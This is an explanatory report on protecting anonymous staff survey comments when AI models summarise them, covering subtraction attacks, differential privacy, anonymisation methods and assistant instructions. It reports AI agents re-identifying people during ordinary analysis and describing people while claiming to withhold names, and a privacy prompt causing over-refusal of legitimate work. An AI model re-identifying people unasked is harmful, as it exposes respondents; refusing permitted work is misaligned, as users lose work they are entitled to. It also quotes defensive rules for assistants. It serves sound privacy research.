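| The whole team | 8 | All but one are happy |
| People who work days | 5 | All are happy |
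| People who haven't come back from leave this year | 6 | All are happy |

The unhappy person must work nights and have come back from leave, and only one member of the team fits both descriptions. Every question passed the minimum, and none of the answers included a quotation or a score.

A refusal can reveal as much as an answer. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss bullying because too few people mentioned it, the manager learns that someone did. To prevent this, the assistant would have to give the same reply when nobody had mentioned bullying. Repeated requests are also a risk, since an assistant that writes a new summary each time may include a different detail in each version.

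### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is a fixed report. The preparer decides before the survey which results to publish, checks what readers could learn by combining them, and releases nothing else. Denning and Schlörer describe this as secure but a lot of work for large databases, where the checks cover many tables and go out of date as records change. A team of eight takes little work because the report can be one set of results for the whole team. A chat assistant can still answer questions about that report if it has no access to the survey answers behind it.

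Another remedy is to keep a record of past questions. Denning and Schlörer describe a program called the audit expert, which stores each answered question as a row with one column per person, marked 1 if the question included that person and 0 if not. Before answering a new question, the program checks whether any combination of rows would isolate one person. For example, once it had given the support team's average, it would refuse to give the average of any seven members.

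The check is fast enough for small databases, but it protects only against exact results for one person. A reader could still learn the total for two people, or a good estimate for one. The order of the questions also matters, because answering one may mean refusing later ones. In a workplace, the record of past answers would have to cover everyone with access, since the manager and the head of department could compare answers. This record would also be hard to keep for prose, because the program has to work out which people each sentence describes.

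Refusing any question about a group that overlaps with an earlier one would stop trackers. But once the tool had published an average for the whole organisation, it could publish almost nothing else, because every other group overlaps with that one. Denning and Schlörer therefore dismiss the idea as impractical. In a team of eight, the rule has much the same effect as a single fixed report, and less is lost because few breakdowns would be safe anyway.

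Rounding keeps more results available but protects a small team poorly. Suppose the tool had rounded the support team's averages to the nearest half point, with ties going up. The manager would have seen 4.0 for the first seven people and 3.5 for all eight. The seven scores must add up to at least 27 and the eight to at most 29, so the last person gave a 1 or a 2. Rounding up or down at random is harder to reverse, but if the tool makes a new random choice each time, a user can repeat the question and average the answers. Denning and Schlörer's solution is to give equivalent questions the same answer. That is difficult even in a formal query language, and harder when people can phrase a question however they like.

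The last remedy is to wait until more people have answered. If the minimum is five, the tool could publish its first results after five responses and update them only after five more. A team of eight would never reach ten responses, so its manager should see nothing until the survey closes. Waiting doesn't help when one person leaves between two annual surveys. In that case it is safer to report the change over time for a larger department. Glint can show the manager of a small team the results of a larger group, according to Microsoft's *Viva Glint* (2024). This protects the small team only if its manager can't also see the results of all the other teams in that group and subtract them.

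For a team of eight, the best choice is usually one fixed report, published after the survey closes and identical for every reader.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what readers can learn about one person even if they combine many results. It does this by adding random noise, so that any published result would have been almost as likely if that person had answered differently. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of the survey data that differ only in one person's answers. A method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

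Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. δ (delta) allows for a very small chance that the limit fails, and it is zero in simple methods. At ε = 1, no result can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely under one version as under the other. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that someone gave a 1 rather than a 5, seeing the result can raise that to at most 73%.

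Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, sets out the standard calculation. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the result. If one of eight people changes their score from 1 to 5, the average moves by 4/8, so the sensitivity is 0.5. The tool then draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or 0.71 for the support team at ε = 1. The table gives results for other groups:

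| People | ε | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% of results are within | Highest a 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.5 points | 73% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.3 points | 99% |
| 40 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.3 points | 73% |
| 800 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 points | 73% |

If the support team's true average is 3.5, the published figure could easily be anywhere from 2 to 5, which is nearly useless to the manager. For 800 people, the noise would be too small to matter. Choosing ε = 5 would make the results more accurate, but the published figure might then make the manager almost certain of someone's answer.

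The noise protects individuals equally well in small and large groups. To recover one person's score by subtraction, a reader has to multiply each average by the number of people it covers, which multiplies the noise too. With ε = 1 for each average, the error in the recovered score has a standard deviation of 8 points whether the group has eight people or 800, so on a five-point scale the recovered score is no better than a guess.

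Each new result weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the team's survey has six rating questions and the total ε is 1, each average gets an ε of 1/6. The noise in each average then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which is more than the distance from the lowest score to the highest. Once the total is reached, the tool has to stop answering, which also prevents people from averaging repeated answers.

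### Private summaries of text

Adding noise to a paragraph is harder than adding it to an average. Telling a model to leave out identifying details doesn't make its summary differentially private, as Razeghi points out, because one person's comment can still affect what it writes. The usual solution is to add noise to counts of topics or keywords and have the model write from those counts alone, which gives the summary the same privacy guarantee as the counts.

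*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system to do this for chatbot conversations. Researchers at Google built it as a differentially private counterpart to Anthropic's Clio. The system groups similar conversations using a noisy method and discards groups whose size, after adding noise, is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model describes each group based on its most common keywords.

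The researchers compared Urania's results with those of a simplified copy of Clio that adds no noise. The parts of Urania's ε add up to 17 at the weakest privacy setting and 5 at the strongest, and even 5 is weak protection by the standard of the table above. Between those settings, the share of the copy's topics that Urania also found fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

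The descriptions also became vaguer. For a conversation in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio produced "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model acting as judge still preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored the two systems separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would penalize the loss of detail more.

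They also tested whether an attacker could tell from the summaries if one sensitive conversation was among 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. The attack was simple and barely worked on either system, so the mathematical guarantee is a better reason than this test to trust Urania. Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generator to make, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

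Newer methods keep more detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sorts conversations into categories that suit the analyst's questions, then releases an artificial table with similar statistics. At ε = 1, a model using only that table correctly answered 63% of questions about a dataset of 838,000 real conversations and 71% about 10,000 synthetic ones. Using Urania's output, it correctly answered 6% and 3%. The test favours SHIP, which was designed for such questions, but it shows that a summary of thousands of texts can still be useful under strong privacy.

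Razeghi worked with smaller collections, of 2,000 to 5,000 complaints or reviews, also at ε = 1. The method fixes its list of topics in advance using other texts, adds noise to the total for each topic, and has a model describe the top ten. The output is safe but bland, and one summary of restaurant reviews reports "low" support for long waits, friendly staff and Mexican food without saying what happened. When Razeghi planted a rare topic in the data, it seldom appeared in the results.

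A different approach adds randomness as the model chooses each word and limits how much the private text can influence the choice. *InvisibleInk* (2025), which presents one such method, reports that the best earlier method of this kind needed at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary text generation to produce usable text.

Anyone considering these tools for a survey should check whether they protect a person or only a single text. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. If a survey tool protected each comment separately at ε = 1, someone who answered six open questions could have a total ε of 6. Razeghi's method can instead cap each person's combined contribution, however many comments they write.

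A rule that Liu and colleagues use to select keywords shows why none of this can rescue a summary for the support team. The program counts how many people raised each theme, adds noise, and publishes the theme only if the noisy count is above a cutoff. If each person can raise one theme, ε is 1 and δ is one in 100,000, the cutoff is 11. The chance of publication depends on how many people raised the theme:

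| People who raised the theme | Chance that it appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.001% |
| 8 | 1.3% |
| 11 | 27% |
| 15 | 98.7% |

The summary would almost certainly leave out a complaint about the deployment rota made by all eight members of the support team, but would almost certainly include one made by 15 people across the department.

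## Removing identifying details from the text

A team of eight is too small to protect with random noise, so whoever prepares its summary has to change the text instead. The table shows six treatments of the comment about leave and Tuesday nights, from lightest to heaviest. In this example, the manager knows the rota and the leave calendar, and all eight people take turns on call.

| Treatment | What the manager reads | Who still fits | What the manager can act on |
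|---|---|---|---|
| Mask names | "Since I came back from leave, the Tuesday night deployments keep landing on me." | 1 | The whole complaint |
| Generalise details | "The night deployments keep landing on me." | 3 | How night work is shared out |
| Paraphrase | "After returning from leave, I have repeatedly had to cover Tuesday night deployments." | 1 | The whole complaint |
| Rewrite against a simulated attacker | "Night and weekend work isn't shared out fairly." | 5 | How nights and weekends are shared out |
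| Merge into a theme | "Four people are unhappy with the out-of-hours schedule." | 8 | The schedule as a whole |
| Leave the comment out | Nothing | – | Nothing |

Masking names doesn't help here because the comment contains no names. Masking software also detects dates and might remove "Tuesday", but the leave and the night work would still identify the writer.

Paraphrasing protects this writer less than generalising does, even though it changes more of the wording. It removes the phrase "landing on me", which the manager might recognise, but keeps both facts that point to one person. It works best after someone has generalised the facts.

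To simulate an attacker, the preparer gives a model the comment, the rota and the leave calendar and asks who wrote the comment. The model identifies the writer from the mentions of leave and night work. A second model then changes "since I came back from leave" to "since my circumstances changed". The first model tries again, links the new phrase to a return from leave in the calendar and gives the same name, so the second model deletes the phrase. The comment now fits three people. If the preparer wants it to fit at least five, the second model changes "night deployments" to "night and weekend work" in another round. Without the repeated test, the preparer might have thought the first rewrite was safe.

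The merged version combines this comment with three people's complaints about on-call swaps. The manager can review the schedule and may well fix the Tuesday nights. But every version that protects the writer leaves out the connection to their return from leave.

### How well the treatments stop a web search

*AgentDoxx*, published in October 2026, compares several of these treatments on synthetic interviews based on real people. The researchers began with people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A model listed facts about each person from those pages, then wrote an interview about AI at work in which the person hinted at some of the facts without giving a name. The researchers therefore knew who each of the 822 synthetic interviews was about, which they did not know for Anthropic's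 real interviews. Thirty people who tried to tell the synthetic interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The researchers then told 15 configurations of AI models to identify the interviewees. Most could run up to ten web searches per interview, with results from r/IAmA filtered out. The five best configurations each identified 47% to 48% of the 822 people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% from memory alone. When a search brought up the right person's name, the model gave the correct answer 91% of the time. Professors were much easier to identify than actors, probably because a professor's employer, field and publications are online and together fit only one person.

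The researchers compared the treatments on 143 interviews, using 12 configurations. They chose only interviews that at least one configuration had identified, so the identification rate for unprotected text is much higher than on the full set.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Mean share identified | Highest share for any configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names and similar details | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
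| Paraphrase the risky passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Redact the risky passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Tell the model not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The masking software was Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft. It had little to mask because reviewers had already removed people's names from the interviews. Most of the attackers could still identify people from the ordinary phrasing that remained, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a number of years.

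To find the risky passages, the researchers recorded what the attackers had searched for and which searches had succeeded. A model used these records to mark the words that had identified each person, and the researchers trained a small model to mark similar words in new interviews. Redacting those words removed about six times as much text as masking did and cut the mean rate to 35.1%. Paraphrasing them protected people less, leaving the rate at 48.4%.

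Replacing each identifying fact with a plausible false one of the same type worked about as well as redaction and changed less text. It defeated every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. In other interviews, several attackers noticed contradictions between the facts but attributed them to transcription errors and kept the candidate who matched everything else. The model that made the replacements had a list of the true facts about each person, which someone preparing a survey summary would not normally have.

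The privacy instruction had the lowest mean, but it does not change the text. It therefore protects people only from an assistant that receives and follows it, not from a manager who reads the same text. Its effect also varied widely. Two configurations never gave a correct name after receiving it, while GPT-5 Mini on its lowest reasoning setting fell only from 61.5% to 58.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

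Withholding a name also protects people only weakly. In 1,716 attempts under the instruction, the models declined to name anyone 989 times. In 37% of those cases, the person's name had already come up in the model's searches, and in 58%, the model still described the person, including details such as their occupation, employer and field. In one answer, the model wrote that the name was withheld, then described the person as a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions.

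### Using an attacker to guide the rewrite

Masking software looks for particular kinds of words, so it would miss a remark like the one about a "hook turn" that placed a commuter in Melbourne. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) use a model that can infer personal details from such remarks to guide the rewriting of the text.

Their method, adversarial anonymisation, is the loop of attacker and rewriter described above. The attacker model tries to infer traits such as age, sex and location from the text and explains its reasoning. The rewriter model uses that explanation to remove, blur or generalise the words that revealed those traits. The attacker then tries again on the new text without seeing the old one. The loop ends when the attacker can infer nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds. In one example, the first round removed direct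 references to the writer's sex, but the attacker then found subtler hints in the wording. It could no longer infer the writer's sex after a second rewrite.

Over three rounds, the attacker's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3%, which still left almost half of the inferences correct. The method targets traits, so the results don't directly show whether someone could name the writer. Staab and colleagues also did not try to disguise writing style.

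Their way of scoring a rewrite is useful even without the software. Suppose someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. If a tool masks only the current age, a conventional score would give it half marks for removing one of two clues. Their method would count the rewrite as a failure, because anyone who knows when the iPhone came out can still work out the writer's age. Similarly, whoever prepares a team summary should count how many people still fit the description, regardless of how many details the software has removed.

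AURA, a method from May 2026 presented in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, adds a more realistic attacker and tries to preserve more of the text. It has three stages:

1. An agent with web search tries to identify the person. A model turns the clues it used into categories to hide, such as research area or career stage, in addition to eight standard traits.
2. The loop of attacker and rewriter runs on all of those categories. AURA compares the result with the original and masks only the passages that the loop changed.
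3. A model writes several possible replacements for the masked passages. Other models score each version for what an attacker could infer and for how much useful content it has lost. AURA picks the most private version and uses the second score only to break ties.

The researchers tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews that they had already matched to one person or a few. Three web-searching agents then tried to identify the interviewees from the rewritten interviews. The table gives the number identified as a range, from the least to the most successful agent. AURA's figures cover three versions of AURA that ran on different models.

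| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept | Passages with nothing false added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name masking with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% | Not tested |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% | 68.8% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 10 to 12 | 66.3% | 81.3% |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% | 86.9% |

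The two middle rows are closest to what most people would do, which is to paste the text into an assistant and ask for an anonymous version. The detailed instructions asked the model to keep everything else as intact as possible, and the agents identified about twice as many people as with the brief instructions. But human raters found false information in half of the passages they checked from the brief instructions.

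The raters checked 122 passages from AURA but only 16 from each of the other methods, so AURA's lead over adversarial anonymisation on this measure is weak evidence that it performs better. AURA added something false to about one passage in eight.

The measure of useful content pairs a fact about the speaker, such as being a health researcher, with something the speaker reported, such as giving AI only tasks that are quick to check. A pair counts as kept only if a model can recover both halves from the rewritten text. When the halves are counted separately, AURA kept 96% to 98% of what people reported but only 70% to 75% of the facts about who they were. That is encouraging for a team survey, because the manager mostly needs to know what people said. The comment about Tuesday nights is a hard case because the return from leave is both a fact about the writer and part of the complaint.

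When AURA hid only the eight standard traits, the agents identified about as many people as they did after adversarial anonymisation (an average of 10.7 versus 11). The better results seem to come mainly from using a realistic attacker to find what needs hiding. For the support team, a realistic attacker has the rota, the leave calendar and the team chat, because a web search wouldn't reveal who works nights. Only someone already allowed to see both those records and the raw answers should run such a loop. They should delete the attacker's guesses afterwards, because these amount to a list of who wrote what.

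The study also tested a differentially private method that replaces words at random. At its strongest setting, the agents identified nobody, but none of the useful content survived. At weaker settings, the best agent identified up to 13 of the 53, and the text still lost more than 40% of its useful content.

### Evidence that masking can be very safe

Other researchers are far more positive about replacing names. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, combined 13 programs that detect identifying details and replaced everything that any of them flagged. In 400 German hospital discharge letters containing 2,800 mentions of people, the programs missed one. In a blog post with the same title, Maier (2026) concluded that, with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe". (Pseudonymising means replacing names with substitutes.)

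The study measures four threats, all of which concern names:

- **A missed name.** The programs overlook a name, and the reader sees it in plain text.
- **Frequency matching.** An attacker compares how often each substitute appears with how common real names are. This recovered nobody in any of the four collections of text.
- **Linking documents.** An attacker uses the words around a substitute to match it to the same person in other documents. In emails from Enron, this put the right person first 72% of the time before the replacement and 0.9% after it, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on examples.
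- **A shortlist.** A language model sees one hidden name and picks from ten candidates. On the discharge letters it did no better than guessing.

Unlike a manager with a roster, the model had no rota, calendar or memory of the people on the shortlist. It had at most some of the released text about each candidate. The researchers also deliberately left dates in the letters, although they acknowledge that dates can help to identify people. The linking result for the letters is weak evidence about protection, because the attack found the right person only 2.7% of the time even with the names left in. More than half of the patients appeared in only one document, so the attacker had nothing to compare it with.

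These findings are therefore compatible with *AgentDoxx*, where the attackers succeeded even after people's names were removed. Good detectors can remove nearly every name from a text, but someone who knows other facts about the people may still recognise them. None of the 13 programs would remove the references to leave and night work from the comment about Tuesday nights.

Thorough masking is still useful for tickets and chat logs, which are full of names. Maier and colleagues left 152 names in the Enron emails when they replaced every word that any program flagged, and 1,816 when they replaced only words that at least two programs flagged. Maier describes the leak as the identifier that was missed. But replacing every flagged word also changes many harmless words, about 13% of them in the discharge letters and 38% in the emails. For eight short survey responses, it is easier for a person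 to read them and remove the names.

The choice of substitute can matter too. On English court judgments, the model with the shortlist was right 11% of the time when a false name replaced the real one and 34% of the time when a neutral placeholder did. Maier and colleagues think the model had memorised some of these public judgments and that a false name misled it. An assistant is unlikely to have memorised a private survey, so a placeholder should be safe enough there. Unlike a false name, it also can't be mistaken for the name of a real colleague.

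### What the treatments cost

False details protected the interviewees in *AgentDoxx* fairly well, but they are a bad choice for a team summary. If the assistant changes the comment to "Since I joined the team, the Thursday night deployments keep landing on me," the manager will examine the wrong night and suspect the newest member of the team. A false detail on the open web may fit nobody or a stranger, but in a team of eight it will often fit a colleague. A broader statement that is still true, such as "night work isn't shared out fairly", avoids both problems. Since models sometimes add false details without being asked, the preparer also needs to compare each rewritten statement with the original comment.

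Omission has the opposite drawback. Like a minimum for themes, it can hide a serious complaint that only one person made. Sometimes the preparer can report the problem without mentioning the complaint. If one respondent writes that nobody has tested the backups, the organisation can order a test of every team's backups without mentioning the survey. Human resources could deal with the Tuesday nights similarly, by checking all teams' rotas for people who took on extra night shifts after a period of leave. Checking only the support team, a week after the survey, would make the manager wonder who had prompted it.

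A report of bullying is harder to separate from the person who made it. A vague line in the summary about "respect within the team" may alert the bully without telling anyone else enough to help. The original comment should go to someone outside the team who can act on it, provided respondents were told in advance that this could happen.

It is also hard to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, because the agents in *AgentDoxx* and in the AURA study were outsiders, not colleagues. The treatments might even rank differently against a manager. Removing an employer's name can ruin a web search, but it makes no difference to someone who works there. Removing "since I came back from leave" would hardly affect a web search, but it leaves the manager with three candidates instead of one.

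### Rephrasing before submission

Some survey products now let people disguise their comments before anyone else reads them. In Microsoft's Viva Glint, respondents can ask Copilot to rewrite all or part of a comment, which can "reduce recognizable writing patterns" while keeping the meaning, according to the September edition of *News to Know* (2026), Microsoft's newsletter for Glint customers. Microsoft had planned a general release in May but held a private preview first, and the rollout began at the end of September.

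The tool is off by default, so the support team will have it only if their organisation has switched it on. It works only for respondents who have signed in, so the survey system can identify the writer even if the manager can't. It isn't available for 360s, in which colleagues give feedback on one person. The Swedish survey company Eletive offers a similar option, which its *AI Writing Assistant* page describes as reducing "identifiable language while retaining intent".

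This would help Joe, whose double hyphens and ampersands make him easy to recognise. Copilot might change his comment to "Ticket search is very slow, and nobody is responsible for it", which any of the eight could have written. How much this helps in general depends on how heavily Copilot edits, since Malik and Awan found that correcting only grammar and spelling barely disguised a writer.

It would do much less for the person who wrote about Tuesday nights, because a tool that keeps the meaning of a comment will normally keep the leave and the night work. In July, Microsoft described the tool as helping people to "de-identify" their feedback, which overstates what a change of style can do. In May, Microsoft said that it could increase "perceived privacy" and lead to more candid comments. If people feel safer than they are, they may add details that identify them.

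Two other changes to Glint affect how well the rewriting protects people. Comments now save automatically as people type, so an organisation should find out whether the system keeps the first draft after Copilot has rewritten it. Microsoft also planned a November private preview of a feature that exports comments with selected attributes of their writers, subject to Glint's confidentiality rules. Rewriting a comment in a neutral style won't hide who wrote it if the export also includes their location and length of service.

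Rewriting at this stage does have a big advantage, because the writer is still there to decide what to keep. Someone who has just come back from leave can probably guess that mentioning it identifies them, but may want to keep the detail because it is the point of their complaint. Staab and colleagues suggest showing people what an attacker model has inferred from their text, so that they can judge whether it is safe enough. A survey form could similarly highlight "since I came back from leave", warn that few people on the team fit that description, and let the writer choose whether to keep it.

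## Instructing the assistant and limiting what it can see

Editing a summary hides a commenter's identity from readers but not from the assistant that produced it, which may have access to the original comments, the rota and the leave calendar at the same time. An organisation can tell the assistant not to identify anyone, or withhold the files that make identification possible.

### Linking people during ordinary work

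Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink to find out when AI agents match anonymous records to known people. Each case has two tables of ten records, one anonymous and one of known people or customers. Exactly one person is in both. The tables share five columns. Three are broad, such as the kinds of product a customer buys, and two are distinctive, such as an unusual number of refunds. Each table also has four columns of its own. No name or account number appears in both tables, so an agent can match the person only through quasi-identifiers.

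Some clues were personal habits, some were times and places (such as when someone starts work or enters a restricted area), and some were a mixture. The researchers made 20 pairs of tables for each kind of clue and gave the agents three requests about every pair. In one example, the first request was an ordinary business question about whether customers who review products spend more over time. The second was to check whether any customer appeared in both files. The third was to find the anonymous record of a named customer suspected of posting anonymous reviews.

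On the ordinary requests, which didn't ask for anyone to be identified, Claude 4.5 identified the person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 25% to 50% of cases and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. Ko and colleagues counted an identification at any point in the conversation, so some may not have appeared in the final answer. The requested analyses needed information from both tables, which probably encouraged the agents to join the records.

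When the request named a target, Claude 4.5 found the person in 95% to 100% of cases and GPT-5 in 65% to 95%. Claude 4.5 never refused these requests, and GPT-5 refused seven out of 60, five of them when the clues were times and places. Ko and colleagues suggest that requests with those clues look more like tracking someone. An assistant may therefore be unlikely to refuse a manager who asks about survey comments in ordinary business language.

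The agents could also work with material much messier than two tables. An agent with web access matched ten of 40 search histories, which AOL had released without names in 2006, to specific people, and the researchers could support each match from public records. It also identified six of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, the same number as Li. It correctly named one person in the chat logs from a group of at most 12 people. For that test, the agent had received all 30 masked conversations together and could combine clues from several of them.

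The rerun of the Netflix attack shows that telling an assistant not to identify people can fail to prevent identification. The agents' instructions ruled out any attempt to identify real people, but their task was to match a few blurred ratings to an anonymous record. With four ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 found it 97% of the time. Anyone who knew whose ratings they were could then have linked that person to the record. Similarly, a manager could ask, without naming anyone, which survey response best fits someone who works nights and recently took leave.

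### What a privacy instruction achieves

Ko and colleagues then repeated InferLink with a privacy-aware system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an assistant receives before the user's own request. This one forbade the agent to match records using the shared columns and warned that harmless-looking details, such as times and counts, can identify someone in combination. It told the agent to refuse requests to find an individual and to offer group statistics instead. The table gives averages across the three kinds of clue:

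| Request | Model | Person identified, before and after the prompt | Task completed, before and after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40%, 5% | 82%, 75% |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13%, 0% | 87%, 77% |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77%, 7% | 97%, 92% |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 48%, 7% | 73%, 63% |
| Find anyone in both tables | GPT-5 | 85%, 0% | 85%, 79% |
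| Find anyone in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92%, 7% | 98%, 82% |
| Find a named target | o4-mini | 72%, 20% | 77%, 60% |
| Find a named target | GPT-5 | 85%, 2% | 87%, 82% |
| Find a named target | Claude 4.5 | 98%, 3% | 99%, 45% |

The prompt worked well in most conditions, but when the request named a target, Claude 4.5's task success fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Ko and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, in which the model also refused legitimate work. Some of the failed tasks may have required identifying the target, since the user had asked for that. But GPT-5's success fell by only five percentage points on the same requests, so most of the work was probably possible without the identification. An organisation should test its prompt on the model it uses, and check that the summaries are still good as well as free of names.

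A low rate can still create a high risk over many summaries. If an assistant had a 7% chance of identifying someone in each summary and wrote one for the team every month, the chance of at least one identification in a year would be 1 − 0.93¹², or 58%. GPT-5 had no failures in 60 cases, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

All three models date from 2025. The closest results for newer ones come from Huang and colleagues, whose assistants almost never named a sensitive trait when told to protect privacy but sometimes hinted at it. In *AgentDoxx*, too, models that withheld a name often went on to describe the person. A prompt for a team summary should therefore cover descriptions and hints as well as names. For the support team, it could read:

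> Summarise what the team said. Do not name, describe or hint at the writer of any comment, and do not say whether two comments came from the same person. Do not mention leave, night work, seniority or dates. Do not confirm or rule out any guess about who wrote something, and give the same reply to every such question.

The preparer can draw up the list in the third sentence before anyone answers the survey, by checking the roster for descriptions that fit fewer than five people, such as night work, a return from leave or seniority. The assistant can then avoid these details without being told whom they describe.

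### Keeping the files apart

An instruction asks the assistant not to use information it has, while separation keeps the information from reaching it, so a cleverly worded question can't extract it. In InferLink, neither table alone was enough to make a match. Withholding one would have prevented every identification, but would also have made the ordinary analysis impossible. A survey summary avoids this tradeoff because the assistant can report what people said without knowing who is on the team.

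A separated version of the support team's survey could have four parts:

| Part | What it receives | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model that labels themes | Comments, one at a time and in random order | Respondent codes, submission times, the roster, past messages |
| Ordinary program that counts people | Respondent codes and theme labels | Names |
| Model that writes the summary | Comments on themes that enough people raised | Respondent codes, submission times, the roster, past messages |
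| Chat assistant for the manager | The finished summary | The comments |

The first model sees one comment at a time so that it can't combine clues from several, as the agent did with the chat logs. The random order matters because survey files often list responses in the order they came in, and a manager who sent reminders may know who answered last.

Both models should run on a separate account with no access to email, calendars, staff files, web search or memory of earlier conversations. If the manager runs the summary on their own account, the assistant may be able to open everything the manager can. Leaving the roster out of the uploaded file is not enough if the assistant can find it in a shared folder.

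Some questions require both sources. To learn whether night workers feel more overloaded than day workers, someone has to connect the scores with the rota. An ordinary program can do this and pass on the two averages only if both groups meet the minimum. With a minimum of five, it would pass on nothing about the support team's shifts, but it could compare night and day workers across the department.

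Separation, like instructions, still leaves the manager with the rota and the leave calendar. A summary that mentions the return from leave will therefore identify the person who wrote about it, even if the model had no information about who that was. The text still needs the treatments in the previous section.

Viva Glint has two designs that differ in how much data Copilot receives. According to Microsoft, the tool that summarises comments uses the comments, the survey questions, and any demographic or human resources details that the organisation has set up as filters. It can process only what the signed-in user is allowed to see in their dashboard and reports. It therefore has no access to the rota or the calendar, unless the organisation has made something like shift pattern a filter. But Copilot still has the comments together with some of the quasi-identifiers that could link them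 to people. Microsoft also lets managers read the comments word for word, so keeping the roster from the model does little to protect a distinctive comment. Microsoft says that only Glint administrators have Copilot by default, but an organisation can extend it to selected groups or to everyone.

The second design, called Results Summarization, is closer to full separation. Managers can ask Copilot in chat about scores, trends and comment themes, but Copilot receives only combined results that have already passed the confidentiality thresholds and suppression rules. It can't reveal a hidden score, however a manager words the question, because it never receives that score. Microsoft planned a private preview for November 2026, with general release early in 2027.

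Anyone commissioning this tool should ask how the rule applies to comments, which the preview also summarises and which are harder to combine safely than scores. Copilot also applies filters as it answers and can use the last two closed surveys, so the organisation should check whether a manager could single someone out by comparing overlapping answers. Because the preview runs in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the organisation should also find out whether Copilot can open the manager's email or calendar in the same conversation.

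Culture Amp also applies its minimum before the software writes anything, but readers with permission to see comments may get some of the original comments alongside the summary. An organisation that wants the protection of a separated design would have to withhold that permission from the team's manager.

### Answering questions about who wrote something

A manager who reads a critical summary will often want to know who made the criticisms. If the chat assistant has only the finished summary, it can truthfully answer "Who wrote this?" with: "I don't have information about who wrote the answers, and I can't help work it out. I can go through what the team said about the schedule." An assistant that does have the comments should reply that it doesn't answer questions about who wrote them, without claiming that it lacks the information.

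The assistant should give the same reply to "Was it someone on nights?", even though that question sounds less intrusive. A truthful "yes" about the Tuesday night comment cuts the eight candidates to three. If the manager then asks whether the writer came back from leave this year, a second "yes" leaves one.

Requests to rule people out are harder to refuse because the motive may be good. Suppose the manager asks, "Can you just confirm it wasn't Dana, so that I can talk to her about it?" A truthful "no, it wasn't Dana" narrows the eight candidates to seven, even though it seems to protect Dana and accuse nobody. The manager can then ask about the others in turn, and once seven people are ruled out, the eighth must have written the comment. The assistant should give its usual reply and could offer to draft a message for the manager to send to the whole team.

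When a user guesses who the writer is, the assistant's reply has to be the same whether the guess is right or wrong. A model told to keep the writer's identity secret might still correct wrong guesses. If it answers "no" to every wrong name and refuses to comment only on the right one, the refusal identifies the writer.

Refusing some wrong guesses as well only slows the manager down. Suppose the assistant always refuses when the guess is right, refuses half the time when it is wrong, and otherwise answers "no". After the manager has asked about all eight people, an average of 4.5 candidates remain, including the writer. If the manager rewords the questions and the assistant decides afresh each time, that average falls to 2.75 after a second round and to under two after a third. If the assistant refuses every guess, the manager learns nothing from the refusals.

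The refusal should also use the same wording every time. A model that writes a new refusal each time may reply "I can't confirm that" to one guess and "I see no sign of that" to another, and the manager will notice the difference. An ordinary program could return a standard message whenever a question is about authorship, but it would need a reliable way to recognise such questions.

A manager's claim to already know the answer should not change what the assistant reveals. If the manager writes that Dana has admitted to the comment and asks what else she wrote, the assistant can't check whether she admitted it. Answering would confirm the manager's guess and expose the rest of her survey.

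### What the companies' published rules cover

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main policies on privacy contain no rule specifically for anonymous staff surveys, but several of their general rules apply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, models must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, and users and developers can't override this. What counts as private depends partly on context. The authorship of a confidential survey comment seems to qualify, but the examples in this part of the document concern contact details and financial information.

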